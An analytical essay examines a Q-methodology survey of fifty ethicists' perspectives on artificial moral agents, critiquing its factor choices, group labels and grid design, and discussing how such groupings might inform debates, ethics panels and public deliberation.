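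Zabala and Pascual list parallel analysis among the criteria for choosing the number of factors. It compares the components with those from random data of the same size. Martinho and colleagues don't mention using it, but a rough version is possible. If 50 people sorted 45 statements at random, the five largest components would still account for about a third of the variation, because the procedure extracts some patterns even from noise. The ethicists' five factors account for 57%, so there is real agreement in the data.

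The fifth component, however, is about as large as one would expect from noise. In random data, it would account for about 5.5% of the variation. Perspective 5 accounts for 5%, and the fifth component cannot have accounted for more before rotation, since rotation only makes the shares more equal. This is a reason to treat Perspective 5 as a possible viewpoint that still needs confirmation. It doesn't prove that the group is an accident, because the comparison is strict when the first few components are strong and leave less variation for the others.

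The split among the sceptics is also open to question, since the arrays of Perspectives 2 and 4 correlate at 0.59. For comparison, the highest correlation between two viewpoints in Truijens and van Exel's organ donation study was 0.48. High correlations can be a sign that fewer factors would be enough, and Martinho and colleagues do not report what they found with three or four. Still, merging the two sceptical groups would have hidden their sharp disagreement over whether a computer could ever be a moral agent, which is a good reason to keep them separate.

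### What bootstrapping could show

Bootstrapping estimates how much the results depend on who happened to take part. A computer draws a new sample of 50 from the 50 participants, putting each person back before the next draw, so some people appear several times and others not at all. It then runs the whole analysis on the new sample, and repeats both steps thousands of times. With the four imaginary sorters from the earlier example, one new sample might be Ann three times and Dee once.

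Zabala and Pascual adapted bootstrapping to Q-methodology because the standard analysis gives every statement in a factor the same standard error, even though the members of a group may agree closely on one statement and disagree widely on another. Bootstrapping gives each statement its own margin of error and shows how securely each participant belongs to a group. It also works with small samples. *Risk communication and adaptive behaviour in flood-prone areas of Austria*, a Q study of homeowners, drew 5,000 resamples from only 20 people.

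Resampling the participants with replacement would be a severe test for Perspective 5. Only about a quarter of the resamples would include all three of its defining participants, and about 30% would include one or none. An average resample would include about eight of the thirteen people who define Perspective 1. If something like Perspective 5 kept appearing anyway, some of the other participants would have to share enough of its views for it to form without all three. The results would need careful reading, though, because a person who appears three times in a resample can look like a group of three people who agree perfectly.

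Outsiders cannot run this test from the published data. According to the article, the data are in the supplement, but the supplement contains the five arrays and the comments, not the 50 individual rankings. The survey team could presumably run the test in an afternoon.

Even a good result would leave some doubts. All the resamples come from the same 50 people, so they cannot reveal a viewpoint that none of those people held. They also cannot show that a statement was ambiguous or that the researchers misnamed a group.

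### Do the names fit?

Perspective 2's full name is "Ethical Verification: Safe and Sufficient", but the group scores −2 on statement 10, that the usual safeguards are sufficient to ensure that machines will not hurt people. The name is defensible as a comparison, because the other four groups reject the statement more firmly. It also reflects the group's support for safe and law-abiding machines (+3). But statement 32, the one about verification, is only about how to evaluate machines' moral performance, not whether a machine that passes is ethical enough.

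The comments are another way to check the groups' names. Participants explained the six statements they had placed at the two ends of the grid, so the comments in the supplement by Martinho and colleagues show which statements those were. All nine members of Perspective 2 left comments, but only one commented on the statement about verification. The other eight apparently did not place that statement at either end, although it scores +5 in the array. Five of the nine commented on the claim that machines are a long way from replacing human judgement, and six commented on a claim the group rejects, that machines will inevitably become full ethical agents.

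This can happen without any error because an array is an average, so a statement that everyone ranks fairly high can finish above one that half the group loves and the other half ignores. But it means that these scholars broadly approve of verification, though it is probably not what most of them feel most strongly about.

Something similar seems to be true of Perspective 3. The supplement has comments from six of its eight members. Only one wrote about the existential threat from AGI, and only one other explained the statement about moral uncertainty. Four wrote about ordinary safeguards being insufficient. A name based on safeguards would have been less striking, but perhaps closer to what the members cared about most.

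Comments are available from two of the three members of Perspective 5. Neither commented on the three statements the group ranks clearly higher than any other: that machines will be better moral agents than people, that logic is the ideal way to encode ethics, and that AMAs prevent harm. So no published comment explains the views behind the label "Machines as Superior Moral Agents". One member commented that the existential threat from AGI is real in the long run. The statement about this threat scores 0 in the group's array, so the other two members must have ranked it much lower.

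The name of Perspective 4 has better support. Four of the eight members who left comments placed the statement about conceptual understanding at the top, and all four explained why they thought computers lacked it.

Martinho and colleagues credit Perspective 1 with "moral certainty" because it gives the lowest possible score to statement 18, the one about moral uncertainty. Of the seven members who explained why they had rejected it, three thought that uncertainty was asking for trouble or that autonomous machines need some moral capacity. The other four seem to have read the statement in other ways:

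- Two, in identical words, objected that nobody starts ethical reasoning with a blank slate.
- One would accept uncertainty if there were no better solution, but firmly believed that there was.
- One pointed out that no moral theory commands general agreement and that our understanding of morality might still change radically.

The last comment is a better argument for uncertainty than against it. Only the person who expected a better solution comes close to recommending certainty, because they also thought researchers would eventually decode human morality and train AI on it. In Perspective 5, one participant took the statement to mean that machines should be indifferent to morality. So these scholars probably disliked the statement, but their low scores are poor evidence that they want machines to be sure of one moral theory.

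The researchers also quote half of the blank-slate comment to support a different claim, that Perspective 1 sees no problem in deriving an ought from an is. The comment fits that claim, but its author was explaining statement 18, not statement 17.

The wording of statement 35, that artificial moral agency *is* a primitive form of moral agency, caused a smaller problem. Perspective 3 rejects the statement (−4), but one of the scholars who explained this choice wrote that artificial agency is "currently primitive" but could eventually match or exceed the human kind. This scholar agreed with the statement as written and disagreed with a prediction that isn't in it. Martinho and colleagues summarise the group as denying that artificial agency will *remain* primitive, which fairly describes what the scholar meant.

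Two of the names could also be more neutral. "The way forward" sounds like praise, and people often use "human exceptionalism" as a criticism. The ethicists answered anonymously online, which made it harder to ask them later whether they thought the names described them. By contrast, Truijens and van Exel interviewed their participants face to face and used the interviews to refine their interpretations.

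### Slips and a rigid grid

The member of Perspective 1 who misplaced the statement about the threat from AGI put it at −5, but apologised in the comments and said it belonged at +5. If all thirteen members counted equally, correcting this would raise the group's average by about three quarters of a place. That might move the group from slight disagreement (−1) to neutrality, but it would still be far from the +5 of Perspective 3. In a group of three, the same correction would raise the average by more than three places.

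The mistake was found only because the participant had to explain that choice. The other 39 placements required no explanation, so a misplaced card in the middle of the grid would have gone unnoticed. In the organ donation study, an interviewer read each statement aloud and was in the room while the person sorted them.

Two of the sorts that define Perspective 1 carry identical comments, and may be duplicates.

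One scholar in Perspective 3 thought the grid had distorted their view. They had to move statements around to fit its fixed columns, so their top three were not necessarily the ones they would have picked. They also said the software stopped showing the full text of a statement while they were moving it. This is arguably the more serious complaint, because forced choices are part of the method, but participants should be able to read the full statement while ranking it.

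Before their main study, Truijens and van Exel tested their materials on two groups of five people, who wanted more room at the ends of the grid. The researchers then increased the outer columns from two spaces to three. The ethicists' grid also had three spaces in each outer column, so it was not unusually tight. Martinho and colleagues do not describe a pilot, and even a small one might have revealed the display problem and the different readings of statement 18.

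### The quarrel over Q-methodology

Some critics object to Q-methodology itself. In *Overly ambitious*, Kampen and Tamás (2014) reviewed the recommended practices, looked at how researchers use the method, and audited it. They concluded that it does not provide the promised insight into human subjectivity. They also thought it does not adequately address threats to the validity of the more modest claims it can legitimately support.

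In *Overly ambitious critics and the Medici Effect*, Brown, Danielson and van Exel (2014) replied that the audit contained many errors of fact and understanding. They compared the critics' attitude with that of the Medicis towards Galileo, and described the audit as part of an 80-year history of ill-advised critiques. They also answered specific objections, including those about the forced grid, the selection of statements, the ratio of participants to statements and researcher bias.

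The quarrel is partly about what "subjectivity" means. Stephenson used the word to mean roughly what a person can communicate about their own point of view, and a ranking does express that. Someone who uses it to mean a person's whole inner experience of a topic will find 20 minutes of sorting inadequate. The dispute largely doesn't affect the ethicist survey, which was meant to find out which opinions scholars hold together, because a ranking is evidence of that on either definition.

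The more modest criticism, that the survey had only 45 statements for 50 participants, is harder to avoid. When psychologists correlate two tests, they can get a more precise result by testing more people. In a Q study, which correlates people, the precision depends on the number of statements. Surveying another 500 ethicists would not make the correlation between any two of the original 50 more precise.

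A Q researcher can reply that the researchers chose the statements deliberately to cover the debate, not as a random sample. That seems right, but it makes the choice of statements very important. Martinho and colleagues left out 158 of the 203 statements they had collected, and another team might have kept different ones and found somewhat different groups. Bootstrapping the participants does not test this possibility. Testing it would take a second study with a different selection from the same 203 statements.

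Researcher bias is possible because the same team chose the statements, decided the number of groups and named them, and one of its members, Adam Poulsen, had already published a defence of moral machines for care. But the team did not control how participants ranked the statements, and two of the five groups are sceptical of artificial morality. Readers can also check the names because the researchers published every score in the five arrays and comments from 37 of the 42 people in the groups, which is much more than many studies provide.

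### What has aged

The participants answered before today's language models existed. They wrote about driverless cars, trading bots, surveillance, and software that helps to decide on bail, loans and jobs. Only one of the published comments mentions a language model. It comes from the scholar in Perspective 2 who had been far more optimistic about morally competent machines until GPT-3 disappointed them. A much better model than GPT-3 might well restore that optimism.

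The ratings of Statement 29 are probably the most dated. It proposes using stories to teach a machine social conventions quickly, and no perspective gives it a positive score. A scholar in Perspective 3 predicted "bizarre machine behavior" and asked what anyone would feed the machine: Herodotus, religious texts, pornography or Harry Potter? Developers have since trained language models on large collections of human writing, including many kinds of stories. The models sometimes behave bizarrely, but they usually follow social conventions well enough to hold a polite conversation.

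Other statements depend much less on technology. Better machines are no new reason to think that an ought follows from an is, or that moral agency requires free will. Zabala and Pascual mention a study in which people repeated their sorts and some views proved more permanent than others. The ethicists' views on these philosophical questions have probably lasted better than their views on how far machines are from replacing human judgement.

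The groups may also have changed, because new technology can separate opinions that used to go together. Members of Perspective 5 trust logic and expect machines to become morally better than people, but the machines that now give moral advice are not the logic-based ones they had in mind. A scholar who held both opinions in 2020 could now be impressed by the advice and give up on logic, or could still trust logic and doubt the advice.

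## What are such groupings good for?

Martinho and colleagues hoped that their five perspectives would make the debate about artificial moral agents (AMAs) better informed. They suggest that authors declare their views on the four disputes at the start of their articles, and that researchers develop the points of broad agreement into shared principles. A grouping could also help someone choose a balanced ethics panel, and it shows which opinions people tend to hold together.

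### Declaring a position

The quarrel over the proposed moratorium on moral robots shows what a declaration could add. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticised six reasons for building AMAs, and sometimes wrote as if all machine ethicists accepted the same ones. For instance, they wrote that anyone who agrees with machine ethicists should expect machines to take over moral roles now reserved for people. Susan and Michael Anderson replied that they had never thought this, and that they would keep people in charge of some decisions, such as those where the ethics is disputed. They considered it inevitable only that machines would act on their own in ways that matter ethically.

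The reply by Poulsen and colleagues opens with a short statement from each contributor, which is close to what the survey team recommends. Some of these statements are very informative. Alejandro Rosas, for instance, expects an AI with human-level intelligence to have the status of a person and to need moral knowledge. The Andersons' statement is less helpful because they write only that they develop principles and practices to ensure that autonomous systems behave ethically. They give their view of moral agency later, in an argument about inevitability. They think machines lack the qualities that make people responsible, and that this is good because the blame should fall on the designers.

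Rosas and the Andersons defend the same project but have very different ideas of what it would produce. If every contributor had answered the same four questions, readers would have known this from the start, and the critics could have said whose view they were attacking.

Four answers would not cover everything. Sison and Redín point out that van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not explicitly base their case on a particular school of ethics, and neither do their critics, Formosa and Ryan. Authors would also have to define their terms. One scholar in Perspective 2 used "agency" to mean the capacity to act in an environment and concluded that any machine whose decisions have moral implications has a primitive form of moral agency. Someone who thinks agency requires consciousness could deny this without disagreeing about any actual machine.

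### Turning agreement into principles

One possible shared principle is statement 6, that machines need moral competence because nobody knows what they will do in new situations. All five groups accept it, but they disagree about whether the machine or a person should have the competence, and members of Perspective 4 disagree about this even among themselves. One member of that group thought competence would give machines "a rough idea of what to do", according to the comments Martinho and colleagues published.

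Suppose a research funder adopts this sentence as a rule. One team proposes a medicine robot that a nurse supervises by video, and another proposes a robot that reasons about refusals itself. Both teams can claim to follow the rule, but it still excludes a robot that works alone at night with no moral reasoning and no nurse watching. People who agree on a vague sentence therefore agree only to reject what every reading of it excludes. That agreement may be useful, but it is usually much narrower than the sentence suggests.

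A group can also agree on average with a statement that some of its members reject. In Perspective 2, the average view is slight agreement (+1) that ethical design should go beyond prohibiting unethical behaviour. But one of the group's nine members apparently put this among the three statements they disagreed with most, and wrote that we should focus on not making unjustified moral mistakes. Anyone drafting principles should therefore ask people about the exact wording instead of relying on the averages.

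Kim and Ahn (2026) note in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* that principles such as fairness and privacy give a direction but do not settle what to do when they conflict. For example, all five groups want machines to be able to infer what people want, but a care robot may have to watch a patient closely to do this, and she may want to be left alone.

### Filling a five-seat panel

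A hospital wants a panel of five ethicists to advise it on the medicine robot. It recruits two people from Perspective 1 and one each from Perspectives 2, 3 and 5. The panel looks varied, but nobody on it represents Perspective 4.

The published scores show what could go wrong. On six statements, one perspective is alone on its side of the grid and the other four are all on the opposite side. If a panel omits that perspective, its members may seem to agree on something that ethicists actually dispute:

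| Perspective left out | What the other four agree on |
|---|---|
| 1 | Technological progress does not require artificial morality. |
| 2 | Nothing new |
| 3 | Nothing new |
| 4 | Computers do not lack the understanding needed for moral agency. Programs can be moral agents without free will. Developing AI with moral reasoning will improve our understanding of morality. |
| 5 | AMAs do not prevent machines from hurting people. Logic is not the ideal way to encode ethics. |

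Leaving out Perspective 4 creates the most false agreement. The hospital's panel might never discuss whether the robot understands what a refusal means, and the hospital could easily assume that the question was settled. It is far from settled, since two thirds of the philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey deny that there is any understanding in the Chinese room.

Leaving out Perspective 3 would not create false agreement, but it would remove the only strong supporters of moral uncertainty. Leaving out Perspective 2 would probably lose the least, because Perspective 4 includes similar views on what to do about moral machines.

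Giving each perspective one seat on a panel works well if the panel's job is to produce arguments, but badly if it votes. Three of the five perspectives broadly favour giving machines morals, so the sceptics would tend to lose three to two. But the number of perspectives depends partly on how many factors the researchers kept. Without Perspective 5, which has the weakest statistical support, the vote would be tied.

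The hospital would also need to know what its candidates think now, which it could find out by asking them to rank the 45 statements. It should not assume that a complete set of ethicists is enough for a panel, because the statements came from publications about AMAs, and patients and nurses may have concerns that the statements don't cover.

### Opinions that go together

People who group papers instead of scholars can only use what each author chose to discuss. Reiter and colleagues summarise ten papers by their reasons for and against AMAs, and list the reasons in favour as "not specified" for four of them. Their authors may still see some good in moral machines. Fossa's division into continuity and discontinuity views is more informative about moral agency, but it doesn't show what people on either side think about logic or existential risk.

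The rankings separate some opinions that one might expect to go together. Perspective 2 combines slight agreement that developing moral AI will improve our understanding of morality (+2) with firm rejection of the idea that AMAs will be our moral teachers (−4). This combination is sensible, because an engineer may learn a lot about promises by trying to program a robot to keep them, even if the robot never says anything interesting about promises. A reviewer could easily miss the difference and group both claims as "benefits for moral knowledge".

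The comments also show scholars drawing different conclusions from the same fact, that people disagree about ethics:

- A scholar in Perspective 2 inferred that ethics cannot be reduced to an algorithm, since otherwise there would be more consensus after centuries of debate.
- One in Perspective 3 inferred that machines should be uncertain about morality.
- One in Perspective 4 inferred that building moral machines will not help us understand morality, because we cannot even agree on which moral system is best.

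A review that sorted papers by their reasons might group these three people together, although they disagree about what to build. The first inference is also rather weak, because people who do not know which method to use can disagree for centuries about a question that has a computable answer.

### Are ethicists' opinions evidence?

None of these uses requires ethicists to be better than other people at finding out what is right, but a hospital that wants to follow their advice has to assume that they are. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have some claim to expertise because they have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and theories, and have time to think about moral problems and collect the relevant facts. These advantages should help them find the right answer, though they don't guarantee it.

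Michael Cholbi later argued that moral experts face a credentials problem, because the people who need them are badly placed to recognise them. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but to check an ethicist's record we would already have to know the right answers. Sarah McGrath has likewise stressed that we have no independent way to test people's moral judgement.

Researchers who test moral software have the same problem. Kim and Ahn built an adviser out of several language models and compared four versions of it, running each 500 times. Language models within the system scored the advice. Kim and Ahn accept that the scores only compare the versions with one another and do not show that the advice is morally sound. Having ethicists score it instead would have helped only if ethicists are good judges of moral advice.

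McGrath also examined why it seems odd to defer to others on purely moral questions. It isn't odd to take a pill because a doctor recommends it. But suppose a man stops lying to his mother about her illness only because an ethicist told him to, without understanding why the lie was wrong. He now does the right thing but seems to be missing something. A common explanation is that a good person understands the reasons for acting well. A scholar in Perspective 4 made a similar point about machines as moral teachers, writing that morality cannot be taught "simply through information transfer".

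This objection is weaker for a hospital than for the man. The hospital has to decide about the robot even if its managers don't fully understand the ethics, and it owes patients an explanation. Saying only that five ethicists approved the robot would be a poor explanation. The hospital could do better by giving the ethicists' arguments, which patients can examine and object to.

Disagreement further limits how much the opinions can prove. For example, if all 42 scholars who define a perspective followed their group's score on statement 14, that ethics cannot be reduced to an algorithm, 18 would accept it and 24 would reject it. At most 24 of them (57%) could then be right, so on this question they would on average be at best slightly more reliable than a coin toss. This calculation is only about these 42 scholars, so they don't need to represent all ethicists.

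Disagreement among ethicists does not show that every view is equally good or that nobody knows the answer. Some philosophers think we should become much less confident when equally well-informed people disagree with us. Others think we may keep our view if our reasons are better. McGrath is fairly sceptical, holding that many controversial moral beliefs fall short of knowledge, because we have no good reason to think that the people who disagree with us are the ones who are mistaken. The safest conclusion for the hospital is that it should not rely on one ethicist's opinion about a question on which the perspectives differ.

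Agreement is better evidence, but only if people reach it independently. Scholars who work on artificial moral agents read one another's papers, so agreement among 50 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who have thought about the subject separately. It also matters whether they are experts on what they agree about. All five groups think machines are a long way from replacing human judgement in difficult moral situations, but this is largely a prediction about technology, which engineers may be better placed to make than philosophers.

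### Misuses

The sizes of the groups do not show how common each view is among ethicists, because Martinho and colleagues did not recruit a sample that could show this. Perspective 1 has 13 of the 42 defining sorts, and a company selling care robots could easily make the mistake of reporting that "31% of ethicists" consider moral machines the way forward.

Another mistake is to assume that a group's label accurately summarises its views. A minister might read the name "Ethical Verification: Safe and Sufficient" and announce that a whole school of ethicists considers certification enough, when that group doubts that the usual safeguards will keep people from harm. Labels can also affect what people come to believe. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a response to the philosopher Jonathan Birch's manifesto for a centrist position, warns that the political frames people use early on may influence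 which ones last. It objects to a picture that puts people who do not care about learning more about AI consciousness on one side, people who do not care about wrongly attributing consciousness on the other, and people who care about both in the centre. Few people would choose to belong to either of the outer groups as described. Similarly, a scholar who thinks that some animals are moral agents but computers are not might reject the label "human exceptionalism" while agreeing with most of that group's views.

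It is also a mistake to sort individuals into these groups. One scholar whose ranking helps to define Perspective 3 commented that any program captures only part of ethics, that a moral teacher should never be a machine, and that people remain the only "full-fledged" ethical agents. Someone who read only these comments would probably place the scholar in Perspective 4. The ranking as a whole was closer to Perspective 3, but the scholar might still be unwilling to defend moral machines.

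Few later papers seem to have used or misused the five perspectives. The survey is not among the ten papers Reiter and colleagues sorted, perhaps because they prioritized philosophical arguments over empirical studies.

### Living with disagreement

Recent work on AI consciousness considers what people should do if such a disagreement lasts. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* argues that we should not expect people to come to agree. Experts are already divided over whether an AI system could be conscious and whether people owe digital minds any moral concern, and so is the public.

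Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, propose ongoing public deliberation. They hope it will uncover or create an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same policy despite disagreeing about consciousness. Suppose a company wants to shut down a companion chatbot. People who think the chatbot may be conscious could demand a notice period for its sake, and people who find that idea absurd could support the same period for the sake of users attached to it. Where there is no overlap, Bales and Gabriel suggest compromises that give every side something. They admit that deliberation is slow and hard to sustain, and think it needs mutual respect and what they call "democratic hope".

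A grouping of views can help with this by showing where people might support the same policy for different reasons. For example, the hospital could require that a nurse be able to overrule the medicine robot. A member of Perspective 4 could support this because the robot doesn't understand refusals, and a member of Perspective 3 because the robot may have the wrong moral principles. But they would still disagree about how much the robot should decide when no nurse is available, and the hospital would need a compromise on that.

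Poibeau argues in *The Wrong Question* that the debate about consciousness distracts people from the more consequential matter of the institutions already forming around AI systems. People describe these systems as autonomous agents but govern them as objects that will always remain under control, and Poibeau thinks this contradiction deserves more attention. The objection is fair if deliberation stays on metaphysics. It has less force against Bales and Gabriel, because an overlapping consensus is an agreement about policy, and people can agree on who is responsible for a machine's mistakes without first deciding whether it is conscious.
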